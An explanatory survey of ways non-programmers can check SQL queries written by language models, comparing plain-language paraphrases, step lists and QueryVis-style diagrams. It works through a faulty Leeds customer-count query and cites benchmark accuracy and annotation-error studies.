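# Diagrams, sample rows and editable steps for checking generated database queries and code without programming skill

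## The problem of checking a query one cannot read

Text-to-SQL translates a question in ordinary language into a query in SQL, the standard language of databases. Someone types a question, a language model writes the query, and the database runs it and returns a number or a table. This is useful because most people with questions about data never learned SQL, but for the same reason they cannot read what the model wrote. They know the question, and perhaps the data, but have no direct way to tell whether the query answers it.

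Researchers have built several displays to help people check queries they cannot read. Some draw the query's logic as a diagram. Others run the query on a few rows and show what is left after each step, or write out the steps so that the user can edit them. A simpler alternative is a paraphrase, one sentence that restates in plain language what the whole query asks for. The central question is whether inspecting steps helps people find errors better than reading a paraphrase does. Explaining why this question is hard requires a little SQL and an example of a wrong query.

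### Tables, clauses and execution order

A database keeps its data in tables. Suppose a shop has two. The table `customers` has one row per customer, with columns for name and city. The table `orders` has one row per order, with columns for the customer (the name of whoever placed it), the amount and the date. Only the name ties an order to a city, so any question about Leeds and money needs both tables. (A real shop would use customer numbers, since two people can share a name. The example assumes that they don't.)

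A SQL query is made up of clauses. FROM names the tables to read, and JOIN pairs each row of one table with the rows that match it in the other. An ordinary join drops a customer who has no orders, while a LEFT JOIN keeps her. WHERE filters rows one at a time. GROUP BY puts rows into groups, such as one per customer, and functions such as SUM and COUNT then return one value per group. HAVING filters the groups. SELECT lists what the query returns. A query can also be nested, which means it sits in brackets inside another query that treats its result like a stored table.

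Clauses take effect in a different order from the one in which people write them. SELECT is written first but takes effect nearly last. The execution order is FROM and JOIN, then WHERE, GROUP BY, HAVING and SELECT, followed by any sorting (ORDER BY) and limiting of the number of rows (LIMIT). A database engine may rearrange the work for speed, provided the result stays the same. In the example, WHERE acts before GROUP BY groups the orders by customer, so a plain WHERE condition can test the amount of one order but not a customer's total spending.

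### The Leeds query

The question is "How many customers in Leeds spent more than £100 in 2025?" A model writes this:

```sql
SELECT COUNT(*)
FROM customers
JOIN orders ON orders.customer = customers.name
WHERE customers.city = 'Leeds'
  AND orders.date >= '2025-01-01'
  AND orders.date < '2026-01-01'
  AND orders.amount > 100;
```

Suppose that the join produces these eight rows:

| customer | city | amount (£) | date |
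|---|---|---|---|
| Amira | Leeds | 60 | 2025-03-04 |
| Amira | Leeds | 70 | 2025-06-19 |
| Ben | Leeds | 120 | 2025-02-11 |
| Ben | Leeds | 150 | 2025-09-02 |
| Ben | Leeds | 110 | 2025-11-28 |
| Chloe | Leeds | 200 | 2024-12-20 |
| Chloe | Leeds | 40 | 2025-05-07 |
| Dev | York | 300 | 2025-07-15 |

Three rows survive the WHERE clause, all of them Ben's, and the query returns 3. What it has counted is orders above £100 that Leeds customers placed in 2025. The correct query adds up each customer's orders first and counts customers afterwards:

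```sql
SELECT COUNT(*)
FROM (
  SELECT customers.name
  FROM customers
  JOIN orders ON orders.customer = customers.name
  WHERE customers.city = 'Leeds'
    AND orders.date >= '2025-01-01'
    AND orders.date < '2026-01-01'
  GROUP BY customers.name
  HAVING SUM(orders.amount) > 100
) AS big_spenders;
```

Now WHERE leaves six rows, GROUP BY puts them into three groups with totals of 130, 380 and 40, HAVING keeps two of the groups, and the outer query returns 2.

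The wrong query has two errors that partly cancel. It counts Ben three times, and it misses Amira, who spent £130 in two small orders. A programmer who spots only the first error would write `COUNT(DISTINCT customers.name)`, which counts each name once. The answer would then be 1, which is still wrong.

Nothing on the screen reveals any of this. The query runs and returns a whole number of about the right size, and it contains Leeds, 2025, 100 and a count. A manager with thousands of customers who sees 412 has no expected figure to compare it with. Even running the correct query alongside might not help her. If the data lacked Ben's November order, for example, both queries would return 2.

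Alrashed, Sukoon and colleagues (2026), in *Developing and Benchmarking Verification Algorithms to Improve Text-to-SQL Generation*, use the term "deceptive failures" for queries that run but miss the intended result. A query that fails to run is much less of a worry, because the user sees the failure and the model can use the error message to try again. In *Querying an astronomical database using large language models* (2026), Claude Opus 4.6 repaired all but one of its execution errors this way, excluding timeouts. The same self-correction did not help with queries that ran but missed the intended result.

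### How often leading systems get it wrong

Most tests measure execution accuracy, the share of generated queries that return the same results as a human-written reference query on the same database. On BIRD, a benchmark built on large and often messy databases, Google claimed first place in June 2026 with 80.04% for its Gemini-SQL2 system, against about 72.8% for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and 70.9% for Claude Opus 4.6, according to The Decoder's *Google Research's Gemini-SQL2 tops text-to-SQL benchmarks by a wide margin*. Data engineers and database students scored 92.96%, according to BIRD's *A Big Bench for Large-Scale Database Grounded Text-to-SQLs*. By Google's figures, the three systems got about 20% to 29% of the questions wrong.

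Scores vary widely with the setting. Databases in XLANG Lab's *Spider 2.0* often have more than 1,000 columns. On the leaderboard for its version hosted on Snowflake, a cloud database service, the best purpose-built system scored 90.31% as of May 2026, while a plain agent running Claude 4 Sonnet, a 2025 model, scored 25.78%. On *EntSQL* (2026), where the answer depends on business rules in long company documents, the best system averaged 15.9%.

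Deployed systems may be much weaker than the leading ones. *Can LLM Agents Be Forward-Deployed Engineers?* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that an engineer at a large enterprise built on a small model and put into production. It scores 79.9% on the older and easier Spider benchmark and 25.3% on BIRD. On the customer's own questions, the acceptance test checked only that the database could compile the SQL fast enough. The Leeds query would have passed this test, which 6 queries in 100 failed.

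Three papers from 2026 count silent errors, though none gives a rate for the strongest current models. In *DRL* (2026), the older GPT-4o failed 471 of 1,000 questions, including 254 through errors of meaning such as wrong joins, filters or aggregation, 38 through syntax or type errors, and 47 by naming a column that did not exist. *Schema-Aware Localisation (SAL)* (2026) reports 174 failures of meaning, all of which ran without an error, and attributes an estimated 60–70% of them to missing grouping or aggregation at the wrong level, as in the Leeds query. *Certified Against Which Oracle?* (2026), a study of four mid-sized models, found 288 semantic errors, including 129 wrong filters, 44 wrong joins, 31 wrong aggregates and 30 wrong groupings. The Leeds query could fit several of these categories, since its author put a condition on a total into a row filter, so the split between categories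 is less reliable than the finding that such errors are common.

Models also seldom warn the user that a question is flawed. In *PremiseSQL*, Lin, Li and colleagues (2026) gave sixteen models 1,800 questions with a deliberate flaw, such as an ambiguous term or a column that the database lacks. Under ordinary instructions, the models detected about 32% of the flaws on average and mostly wrote a query anyway. Claude Opus 5.5 detected the most, at 49%.

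### Wrong answers in the answer key

All the accuracy figures above depend on the reference queries, many of which are wrong. *Automated Validating and Fixing of Text-to-SQL Translation with Execution Consistency* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes SQLDriller, a tool for finding them. A model writes several candidate queries for each benchmark question, and a checker searches for small tables on which the candidates return different results. A language model then works out the answer to the question directly from those tables. If the reference query returns something else, SQLDriller flags it and proposes a fix.

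One of the faulty examples they found asks for the name of each aircraft and how many flights it completed. The reference query uses an ordinary join. If the database holds an Airbus with one flight and a Boeing with none, the query returns the Airbus with 1 and omits the Boeing, which should appear with 0. This small example exposes the mistake, but reviewers had missed it, although Spider's creators spent over 450 hours checking their questions.

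After SQLDriller had made its corrections, four senior students reviewed every question in the two test sets. They found wrong reference queries for 810 of the 2,147 questions in Spider's test set (37.7%) and 768 of the 1,534 in BIRD's development set (50.1%). Jin and Zhu (2026), in *Pervasive Annotation Errors Break Text-to-SQL Benchmarks and Leaderboards*, audited a smaller BIRD set with a different method and found faults in 263 of 498 items. They also found faults in 76 of the 121 Spider 2.0-Snow items with public reference queries, though in a version that predates an October 2025 update. They count ambiguous questions as faults, which raises the totals. *Certified Against Which Oracle?* reports suspected defects in 17.5% of its 508 questions. The share depends on how strict the auditor is, but even the lowest estimate is about as large as the gap between Gemini-SQL2's score and a perfect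 one.

Correcting the references raises some scores and lowers others. All six models that Yang and colleagues re-scored did worse, with DAIL-SQL falling from 83.7% to 61.8% on Spider. Of the sixteen systems that Jin and Zhu re-scored on 100 corrected BIRD questions, twelve did better, and one, CHESS, rose from 62% to 81%. The difference may be partly because Jin and Zhu also rewrote unclear questions and hints, which makes the task fairer to a model. Yang and colleagues trace a quarter of the wrong predictions they examined (42 of 168) to errors in the training examples, so some models had learned the annotators' mistakes. A BIRD score of 80% therefore does not mean that one query in five is wrong.

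Some of the faulty references closely resemble the Leeds query. In twelve cases, correcting the reference query alone changed the score of CHESS's answer from wrong to right, and in five of these the annotators had left DISTINCT out of a count. Another system had made the same omission on two questions and lost credit for them when the references were corrected. Alrashed and colleagues found a BIRD question about the number of cities in Orange County, Virginia, whose reference query counts rows instead of distinct cities. The result happens to be correct for Orange County, but the same method would give the wrong number for Loudoun County, which has 36 rows and 16 distinct cities.

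This is discouraging for non-programmers, since people who know SQL made these mistakes and others who know it missed them. But the most common fault Jin and Zhu found, in 152 of the 263 faulty BIRD items, was misunderstanding the data or its layout, and other faults came from not knowing the subject. One annotator took "K-12" to mean grades 1 to 12 and so accidentally counted kindergarten pupils. A school administrator who knew no SQL would have caught that if she had been shown which pupils the query counted.

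### Understanding, detection and repair

Checking a query involves separate abilities, and a display may help with one but not the others. Understanding means being able to say what the query does, for example, that it counts orders above £100. Error detection means noticing that this does not match the question. Error repair means correcting the query, either by editing it or by rewording the question.

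In practice, a person can have one of these abilities without another. A manager can detect the Leeds error without understanding the query if it returns 900 and she knows that the shop has only 600 customers in Leeds. She can also understand the query and miss the error, because "orders above £100" and "customers who spent more than £100" sound alike to someone in a hurry. The programmer who added DISTINCT detected an error but failed to repair it. The user studies differ in which of these abilities they measure, so their results are not always comparable.

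Detection needs two numbers. The hit rate is the share of wrong queries that the user rejects. The false-alarm rate is the share of right queries that the user rejects. (Alrashed and colleagues report the false acceptance rate, which is one minus the hit rate, and the false rejection rate, which is the false-alarm rate.) Take a model that gets 80 queries right out of 100, and three users who judge all of them:

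| User | Wrong queries rejected (of 20) | Right queries rejected (of 80) | Hit rate | False-alarm rate | Correct judgements (of 100) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accepts everything | 0 | 0 | 0% | 0% | 80 |
| Checks each query | 12 | 16 | 60% | 20% | 76 |
| Rejects everything | 20 | 80 | 100% | 100% | 20 |

The user who accepts everything scores 80%, exactly the model's own accuracy, without having looked at a single query. The user who checks catches most of the errors and still scores lower. If the model is right with probability *p*, and the user has hit rate *h* and false-alarm rate *f*, the share of correct judgements is

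*p*(1 − *f*) + (1 − *p*)*h*,

which exceeds *p* only when *h*/*f* is greater than *p*/(1 − *p*). At 80% accuracy the user must be more than four times as likely to reject a wrong query as a right one. At 95% the factor is nineteen. As models improve, then, it gets harder for anyone to beat blind acceptance on this score, however useful the checking may be.

The share of correct judgements also gives equal weight to both kinds of mistake, although in most offices they are not equally bad. Rejecting a right query means a second attempt, while accepting a wrong one may put a false figure into a budget. Alrashed and colleagues use a score from an earlier benchmark, TrustSQL, that gives one point for each right answer the user receives, deducts *X* points for each wrong one, and gives nothing for a query held back. With *X* = 1, the user who accepts everything still leads by 60 points to 56. With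 *X* = 2, the user who checks leads by 48 to 40.

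## The case for a single plain sentence

The easiest check to offer a non-programmer is a paraphrase of the query, which she can compare with the question she typed. Ioannidis and Simitsis (2009) proposed this in *DBMSs Should Talk Back Too*, long before language models wrote SQL. One of their example queries reads the employee table twice, once for workers and once for their managers, and connects the two through a table of departments. They translate it as "Find the names of employees who make more than their managers", which a reader can check without knowing SQL.

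### Why one sentence may beat a list

A paraphrase has the same form as the question, so the user can compare the two directly. Steps follow the structure of the query, so the user or the tool has to match each step to part of the question. SQLsynth, the annotation tool in *Text-to-SQL Domain Adaptation via Human-LLM Collaborative Data Annotation* (2025), uses a language model to link each step to the matching words in the question and marks unmatched steps in red.

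A list also takes longer to check. *Natural Language Interfaces for Databases* (2025) points out that a step-by-step view reduces the effort of checking, but the user still has to read and judge each step. In *Optimizing Query Decomposition for Reliable Validation*, Zhang, Roy and Yang (2026) timed students who knew SQL as they used DecoVal, a system that cuts a query into smaller queries called blocks. The students spent a median of nearly four minutes on each block. Plain-language steps should go faster. Even so, a busy manager may well read one sentence and skip a list of eight, though this is unproven. Ioannidis and Simitsis also concluded that descriptions of data should be short, but they based this only on "some limited interaction with potential users".

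Each step also gives the user another chance to object to something correct. Suppose she wrongly objects to one correct step in 25. If her mistakes are independent, she will reject a correct six-step query about 22% of the time. If the model is right 80% of the time, she would then have to catch nearly nine in ten wrong queries to do better than accepting every query.

The best argument for the paraphrase, though, is that it describes the whole query. Ioannidis and Simitsis describe a query with two nested negations, which finds films for which there is no genre the film lacks. Their short translation is "Find movies that have all genres". If the model left out the condition that ties the inner genre lookup to the outer one, the query would return every film with at least one genre. In a list of steps, one line would lose a few words, while an accurate paraphrase would change from "all genres"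 to "at least one genre".

Zhang and colleagues found a real example of this when they used OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol to judge queries. In one query, a LEFT JOIN kept rows that had no match, and a later grouping turned each of them into an extra row of the result. The join and the grouping were in separate blocks, and each looked right on its own. The model detected the error only when given the whole query. Checking whole queries caught 13 errors that checking block by block missed, although the block-by-block check caught more overall (97 of 243, against 61).

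### Asking whether two questions match

von Däniken (2021), in *Improving a Semantic Parser through User Interaction*, reports a test of the paraphrase with people. A program turns each generated query back into a question by fixed rules. A count becomes "How many ... are there?", a filter on length becomes "with a runtime of at least 60 minutes", and a join becomes a phrase that someone wrote beforehand for those tables. The program never sees what the user asked, so it cannot simply repeat it. The user then compares the generated question with the original and answers yes or no: do they mean the same thing?

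People can do this without training. Untrained crowdworkers' answers correlated strongly with whether the query was correct, and they detected wrong queries with up to 77% accuracy. That is a best case, and its usefulness depends on the model. The model von Däniken used in follow-up work was right 54.9% of the time, so checking at that accuracy would easily beat accepting every query. With a model that is right 80% of the time, a user who catches 77% of wrong queries and rejects 23% of correct ones would be right 77% of the time. That is slightly worse than accepting everything, but the user would still stop about 15 of the 20 wrong queries in every hundred.

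von Däniken, Deriu and colleagues (2022), in *Improving NL-to-Query Systems through Re-ranking of Semantic Hypothesis*, report a higher figure. They showed people a question together with either the sentence generated from its correct query or another question picked at random, and the judgements were right in 94% of cases. But a random question is easy to reject, so this mostly confirms that people can read the generated sentences.

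Real errors are closer to the question than that. In one of the same paper's examples, the user wants the singers who performed in concerts in 2014, but the model filters on the year a song came out and never uses the table of concerts. The generated question contains the odd phrase "singers who were released in 2014 who performed in concerts", which is a clue that the query is wrong. In another example, the user wants the addresses where students currently live, but the model picks their permanent addresses. An accurate paraphrase would have "permanent" where the question has "currently". Someone who knows no SQL can see both errors.

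In the 2021 report, von Däniken also let the user edit the generated question. The program remembers which part of the query produced each phrase and attaches a menu of permitted changes to it. Choosing "of at least" instead of "of more than" changes both the sentence and the query underneath. The trial covered 107 generated queries, of which 47 were wrong:

| Query before editing | Edited, right afterwards | Edited, wrong afterwards | Left alone |
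|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong (47) | 32 | 10 | 5 |
| Right (60) | 5 | 3 | 52 |

Accuracy rose from 56.1% to 83.2%. The hit rate was 89% and the false-alarm rate 13%, and 28 of the 50 edited queries needed only one menu choice. Von Däniken did the editing and knew the tool very well, so ordinary users would probably do worse. But other people had written the questions, and some failures came from misunderstanding what they meant, which is not a problem for users checking their own questions.

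All five harmless edits happened because the rules produced "before 1984" both for dates earlier than 1984 and for dates up to and including 1984, so the only way to find out which one the query used was to open the menu. DISTINCT was the second most common cause of the remaining errors, after ambiguous types of question. People seldom write "different" or "unique" when they ask how many of something there are, so von Däniken could not tell from the question whether "distinct" belonged in the sentence.

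### The Leeds query in one sentence

A missing DISTINCT was also half of what went wrong when the model translated "How many customers in Leeds spent more than £100 in 2025?" Here is one possible paraphrase of its query:

*Count the Leeds customers who spent over £100 in 2025.*

It is short and natural, and it echoes the question almost word for word. The manager compares the two, finds that they match and accepts the answer of 3. Here is another:

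*Count the orders over £100 placed in 2025 by customers in Leeds.*

This sentence is two words longer. She asked about customers and the sentence is about orders, so she can reject the query without knowing what a join is.

The first sentence could pass as a description of all three versions of the query. Accurate paraphrases separate them:

| Query | Result | Accurate paraphrase |
|---|---|---|
| The model's | 3 | Count the orders over £100 placed in 2025 by customers in Leeds. |
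| The programmer's repair with DISTINCT | 1 | Count the customers in Leeds who placed at least one order over £100 in 2025. |
| The correct one | 2 | Count the customers in Leeds whose orders in 2025 add up to more than £100. |

The middle row is harder than the first because "at least one order over £100" is close enough to "spent more than £100" that some readers would miss the difference.

Using fixed rules to turn the query into a sentence does not guarantee a good one either. Rules like von Däniken's always count the values of some column. Given the model's query, they might produce "How many names of customers in Leeds who placed orders with an amount of more than 100 pounds are there?" (leaving out the year). This is technically accurate, since without the word "distinct" Ben's name counts three times, but few readers would notice that the word is missing. The better paraphrase works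 because it names what the query counts.

### Precise wording and the number of steps

Steps can be as vague as a sentence. Here is the model's query in four versions:

| | One sentence | Several steps |
|---|---|---|
| Loose wording | Count the Leeds customers who spent over £100 in 2025. | 1. Find the customers in Leeds. 2. Keep those who spent over £100 in 2025. 3. Count them. |
| Precise wording | Count the orders over £100 placed in 2025 by customers in Leeds. | 1. Pair each customer with each of their orders. 2. Keep the pairs where the customer is in Leeds and the order is from 2025 and over £100. 3. Count the pairs. |

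Only the two precise versions expose the error. A study that compares precise steps with a loose sentence therefore changes both the format and the precision, so part of the benefit attributed to steps may come from the wording. A fair test needs a precise paraphrase as its control, written from the query with as much care as the steps. No user study has yet made that comparison directly.

Zhang and colleagues' own user study has a similar problem. Twenty students who knew SQL rejected wrong queries in 10 of 11 cases when they judged them in blocks, against 4 of 11 when they judged them whole. But with blocks they also saw a written requirement and a description of the inputs for each block, in addition to the question, database layout and SQL they saw with whole queries. This added text may explain some of the improvement, and the study cannot separate its effect from that of the blocks.

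Their experiment with GPT-5.6 Sol is closer to a fair test, because it used sentences to describe both the whole query and its blocks. The model translated each of 305 queries back into a question without seeing the original question, then rated how similar the two questions were. This caught 43 of the 243 wrong queries. Doing the same for each block caught 153, so splitting a query can help even when the alternative is a paraphrase, at least with long queries and a language model as the judge. But checking by block also rejected 26 of the 62 correct queries, compared with 3 for the whole-query check. The whole-query check was 3.7 times as likely to reject a wrong query as a right one, while the block check was only 1.5 times as likely. If a model's queries are right 80% of the time, accepting all of them would be better than using either check, and the block check falls further short.

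### Where the sentence gets too long

Most of the evidence for the paraphrase comes from queries that suit it. Von Däniken's rules leave out grouping and set operations because they lead to "long unwieldy" sentences. The 2022 version cannot handle nested queries either, and von Däniken and colleagues could keep only 43% of the Spider benchmark's development questions. They would have dropped the correct Leeds query, which needs both grouping and nesting. They argue that people's everyday queries are much simpler than Spider's, which is probably true for many users but less true in large companies. The queries in Zhang and colleagues' experiment, most of them written for questions about an enterprise database, averaged nearly three joins.

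Even a short sentence can be unclear about the order of a query's steps. Von Däniken's example is the average revenue of the films with the highest budget that star Brad Pitt. This could mean the most expensive of his films, or the most expensive films of all, if he is in them. The two readings can give different answers, and two numbered steps would show which one the query computes.

With more nesting, the precise sentence becomes hard to read. Suppose the manager asks, "In which cities did returning customers spend more than the average customer in 2025?" and the model writes this:

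```sql
SELECT city
FROM (
  SELECT customers.city, SUM(orders.amount) AS total
  FROM customers
  JOIN orders ON orders.customer = customers.name
  WHERE orders.date >= '2025-01-01'
    AND orders.date < '2026-01-01'
    AND customers.name IN (
      SELECT customer FROM orders WHERE date < '2025-01-01')
  GROUP BY customers.name, customers.city
) AS returning_customers
GROUP BY city
HAVING AVG(total) > (
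  SELECT AVG(amount)
  FROM orders
  WHERE date >= '2025-01-01' AND date < '2026-01-01');
```

An accurate paraphrase is "List the cities where customers who ordered in 2025 and had also ordered before 2025 spent more in total during 2025, on average, than the average amount of a single order in 2025." The mistake is in the last ten of its 33 words. The query compares what a customer spent in a year with the size of one order, so its threshold is too low. In the eight rows from the first example, the average order in 2025 was about £121, while the average customer spent £212.50.

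The sentence is correct, but a reader has to hold one average in mind while she works out another. She could have a shorter one, such as "List the cities where returning customers spent more than average in 2025", but that hides the error again. As steps, the same query looks like this:

1. Find the customers who ordered before 2025.
2. Add up what each of them spent in 2025, leaving out anyone who ordered nothing that year.
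3. Average these totals for each city.
4. Average the amounts of all orders from 2025.
5. Keep the cities where the figure from step 3 is higher than the figure from step 4.

Step 4 is about orders, but the question is about the average customer. The same kind of mismatch showed that the Leeds query was wrong, and here it appears on its own line.

Ioannidis and Simitsis expected something like this. They thought a sentence describing the result was always preferable to a description of the procedure, but that for complicated queries the procedure might be the only reasonable choice. Where the change comes, they wrote, was "far from understood". Zhang and colleagues put the trade-off into a formula. Let *F* be the probability that a person judges the whole correctly, and *F*₁ and *F*₂ the probabilities for two halves. If her mistakes on the halves are independent, splitting pays when

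*F*₁ × *F*₂ > *F*,

with a small extra charge for the second judgement. If she judges a short sentence correctly 95% of the time and each half 97% of the time, the halves give 94% and the sentence wins narrowly. If she judges the 33-word sentence correctly 60% of the time and each half 90%, the halves win with 81%. These probabilities are invented for illustration. Zhang and colleagues set their own difficulty thresholds partly from known trouble spots in SQL and partly by judgement, and for people who cannot read SQL the crossover point is still a guess.

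## Diagrams of the query's logic

In a nested SQL query, a condition three levels deep may refer to a table in the outermost part, and the reader has to trace it back through the brackets. A diagram shows the two tables as boxes and the condition as a line between them. The main argument for drawing a query is that the reader can see connections she would otherwise have to reconstruct from the text.

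Leventidis, Zhang and colleagues (2020) argue for diagrams in *QueryVis* using a query that finds drinkers who like a unique set of beers. The SQL has blocks nested three levels deep and reads the same table of drinkers' preferences six times. The researchers expect that even people who know SQL may need several minutes to check it. Their system, also called QueryVis, draws the query as six linked boxes, plus a seventh for the result.

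Tools for writing queries as diagrams have existed for decades but have not replaced text. *Principles of Query Visualization* (2022), by the QueryVis researchers Gatterbauer, Dunne, Jagadish and Riedewald, attributes this partly to how people work. Composing a diagram takes many small steps, but people take in a finished one all at once, so diagrams should help readers more than writers. The paper describes an imagined analyst in 2045 who speaks her question to a voice assistant and sees its query drawn on the wall. Users of text-to-SQL systems already need to check queries they did not write. The abstract of Northeastern University's *A Tutorial on Visual Representations of Relational Queries* gives this as a reason to return to the subject, since users cannot easily tell whether a system has answered the right question.

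A diagram also avoids the loose wording that can make a paraphrase misleading. QueryVis draws its diagrams from the SQL by fixed rules, so no language model can hide an error in the query.

### From SQL to boxes and arrows

One of the paper's own examples uses three tables. `Frequents` lists which bars people go to, `Serves` lists which drinks each bar serves, and `Likes` lists which drinks each person likes. The question is who goes to some bar that serves only drinks they like. SQL has no word for "only", so the query uses NOT EXISTS twice. This condition keeps a row if the nested query finds nothing. With the table names written out in full, the query is:

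```sql
SELECT Frequents.person
FROM Frequents
WHERE NOT EXISTS (
  SELECT *
  FROM Serves
  WHERE Serves.bar = Frequents.bar
    AND NOT EXISTS (
      SELECT *
      FROM Likes
      WHERE Likes.drink = Serves.drink
        AND Likes.person = Frequents.person));
```

Read literally, the query finds people who go to a bar that serves no drink they do not like. Suppose Ana goes only to the Fox, which serves ale and cider, and she likes ale but not cider. The inner query finds no row for Ana and cider, so the query treats cider as a drink she does not like and leaves her out.

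QueryVis first translates the SQL into tuple relational calculus, a logical notation that describes which rows must or must not exist. SQL can express the same condition in several ways, such as with NOT IN or NOT EXISTS, and the translation removes these differences.

It then arranges the result as a logic tree, with one node for each block of the query and nested blocks as children. Each node holds the block's tables, its conditions and a quantifier, which states whether matching rows must exist. For the bar query, the tree is a single chain:

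| Level | Table | Quantifier | Conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | `Frequents` | (returns `person`) | none |
| 1 | `Serves` | not exists | same bar as `Frequents` |
| 2 | `Likes` | not exists | same person as `Frequents`, same drink as `Serves` |

The next step, which is optional, removes the double negation. If a "not exists" node has exactly one child and the child is also "not exists", QueryVis changes the first to "for all" and the second to "exists". With *P* for the conditions on the outer rows *S*, and *Q* for those on the inner rows *T*, the reasoning is

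¬∃*S* (*P* ∧ ¬∃*T* *Q*) = ∀*S* ¬(*P* ∧ ¬∃*T* *Q*) = ∀*S* (*P* → ∃*T* *Q*).

In the example, "there is no drink served here that the person does not like" becomes "for every drink served here, there is a row showing that the person likes it".

Finally, QueryVis draws the tree. Each table becomes a box that lists only the columns the query uses, and any filter, such as a minimum price, appears as a highlighted row inside the box. An unlabelled line between two columns means that they must be equal, and a label gives any other comparison. A dashed border around a table means "not exists", and a double border means "for all". A separate SELECT box shows what the query returns. In outline, the bar query looks like this:

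```
SELECT      Frequents                             Likes
person ──── person ◄───────────────────────────── person
            bar ───┐    ╔══════════════╗     ┌──► drink
                   │    ║ Serves       ║     │
                   └──► ║ bar          ║     │
                        ║ drink ───────╫─────┘
                        ╚══════════════╝
```

The arrows give the reading order. Between neighbouring nesting levels, an arrow points from the outer table to the inner one. Between levels further apart, it points from the inner table back to the outer one, so the arrow from `Likes` returns to `Frequents`. A plain line joins tables in the same block. The reader starts at SELECT and follows the arrows to get "find people who go to a bar where every drink it serves is liked by the same person". When the arrows run out, the reader starts again from a box that no arrow points to.

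Leventidis and colleagues compare this query with a simpler one, which finds people who go to a bar that serves some drink they like. Changing "some" to "only" increases the number of words in the SQL by 167%, but the number of elements in the simplified diagram by just 7%. However, they say the two English sentences are about the same length, so the comparison is a good argument against reading SQL but a much weaker one against reading an English paraphrase.

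### What the diagrams leave out

The published version of QueryVis covers queries that select rows using conditions joined with AND, including nested conditions of the kind above. It does not cover OR, GROUP BY, HAVING, functions such as SUM and COUNT, or a nested query in the FROM clause. The correct Leeds query needs all of these except OR, so QueryVis cannot draw it.

The researchers have worked on an extension for grouping and tried it in their experiment on three extra questions, which used SUM or MAX but never HAVING. According to Gatterbauer and colleagues, the online version has supported limited forms of such functions since 2016, but in 2022 they still listed grouping, arithmetic and outer joins (such as LEFT JOIN) among the unsolved problems.

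The wrong Leeds query is simpler, a plain join with a count, and an extended QueryVis might be able to draw it. The `orders` box would contain the row `amount > 100`, and a line would connect that box to a `customers` box containing `city = 'Leeds'`. A manager who knows that each row of `orders` is one order could notice that the test applies to single orders. But she would have to notice that a sum is missing without a drawing of the correct query for comparison.

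The other half of the error, counting Ben three times, is harder to show. A SQL result can contain the same row several times, but the logic behind QueryVis treats every result as a set, in which each row occurs once, so adding DISTINCT to a query makes no difference. It also assumes that no cell in the database is empty.

How much the diagrams help depends on which errors models make. *Schema-Aware Localisation (SAL)* estimates that most semantic errors came from faulty grouping or aggregation, which the diagrams mostly cannot show. *Certified Against Which Oracle?* found that most errors were wrong filters and joins, which the diagrams do show. The diagram of the faulty query about singers in 2014 concerts would have no box for concerts, and a person who knows no SQL might well notice that.

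The proof that a diagram can have only one meaning covers queries with up to three levels of nesting, provided that they are "non-degenerate". Roughly, each condition must involve a table from its own block, and each nested block must connect to the block around it. Leventidis and colleagues say that queries in practice meet these requirements, but a checking tool also has to handle nonsensical queries. In the faulty version of the query for films that have all genres, the missing condition leaves the outer genre lookup connected to nothing. The proof therefore does not cover this query, although its mistake is the kind that a user needs to see.

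### The experiment with 42 crowd workers

Leventidis and colleagues tested QueryVis on workers from Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. Participants had to live in the United States and answer at least four of six questions correctly on an SQL exam. Of the 710 workers who tried the exam, 114 passed, according to the appendix to *QueryVis*. Eighty people started the study, and the researchers removed 38 for rushing or apparently cheating, including 34 for averaging less than 30 seconds per question. The remaining 42 typically used SQL about twice a month.

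Participants read a short tutorial, which took a median of two minutes and explained the diagrams through examples in SQL. They then answered nine multiple-choice questions about the database of a digital music shop. Each question showed a query, and participants chose the correct description from four similar ones in English. For example, they had to distinguish artists who have no album with a certain kind of track from artists who have one album without such a track. Each person saw three queries as SQL, three as diagrams and three as both, in an order that varied between participants. They earned $5.20, plus bonuses for correct and fast answers.

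| Display | Median time per question | Wrong answers | Time compared with SQL | Errors compared with SQL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQL | 79.7 s | 36% | | |
| Diagram | 63.9 s | 29% | 20% less (*p* < 0.001) | 21% fewer (*p* = 0.15) |
| Both | 78.8 s | 30% | 1% less (*p* = 0.30) | 17% fewer (*p* = 0.16) |

The *p*-value is the probability of a difference at least this large if the display had no effect. The only statistically reliable difference of the four is that people read the diagrams faster than SQL. The drop in errors could easily be chance, but it could also be real and the study too small to confirm it. The researchers had calculated that they needed 84 participants to test the time difference and found only half that number. They registered their analysis plan in advance, which makes the time result more credible.

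Including the three grouping questions hardly changed the results. Across all twelve questions, participants took 23% less time and made 23% fewer errors (*p* = 0.06) with the diagrams. The researchers conclude that QueryVis works for grouping too, but each participant saw only one grouping question as a diagram, and the figures don't separate the grouping questions from the other nine.

For someone checking a query, accuracy matters more than saving 16 seconds. Northeastern University's *The story of QueryVis, not just another visual programming language* explains that the designers mean the diagram to accompany the SQL. People who saw both took about as long as people who saw only SQL, but non-programmers would be in a different position because they couldn't read the SQL. The task measured understanding, and participants didn't ask their own questions or decide whether to reject a query,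 though someone who can tell four similar descriptions apart would probably also be better at detecting errors.

### SQLVis, relational diagrams and query patterns

*SQLVis* (Miedema and Fletcher, 2021) draws queries for people learning to write SQL. Miedema and Fletcher argue that tools which hide the syntax do not help with that, so SQLVis draws the query as the learner wrote it. Two versions of the same query can therefore look different in SQLVis, while QueryVis would draw them identically. This suits a student who wants to know what her own text does, but differences that do not affect the answer are no use to a manager who only wants to know whether it is right. Miedema and Fletcher report that their study showed the value of SQLVis for learners, and a separate controlled comparison of displays also included it.

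*On The Reasonable Effectiveness of Relational Diagrams* (Gatterbauer and Dunne, 2024) replaces the reading-order arrows of QueryVis with nested dashed boxes, each meaning "not". In the bar query, one dashed box would surround `Serves`, and a smaller one inside it would surround `Likes`. Every such diagram has exactly one meaning, however deep the nesting and even when a block connects to nothing, so the faulty genre query is no longer a problem. However, the double negation comes back. Gatterbauer and colleagues acknowledged in 2022 that this design needs more "ink" for simple nested queries and makes the change to "for all" harder to apply.

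Relational diagrams can also express OR by combining the results of separate diagrams placed side by side. An OR inside a nested condition must be rewritten first, which can add extra tables. Drawing such conditions well remained a research problem. *A Principled Solution to the Disjunction Problem of Diagrammatic Query Representations* (2024), published at the SIGMOD database conference in 2026, addresses it. The SQL that Gatterbauer and Dunne cover still has no grouping or sums. They also write DISTINCT in every query and assume that there are no empty cells, so the diagrams would show neither half of the Leeds error.

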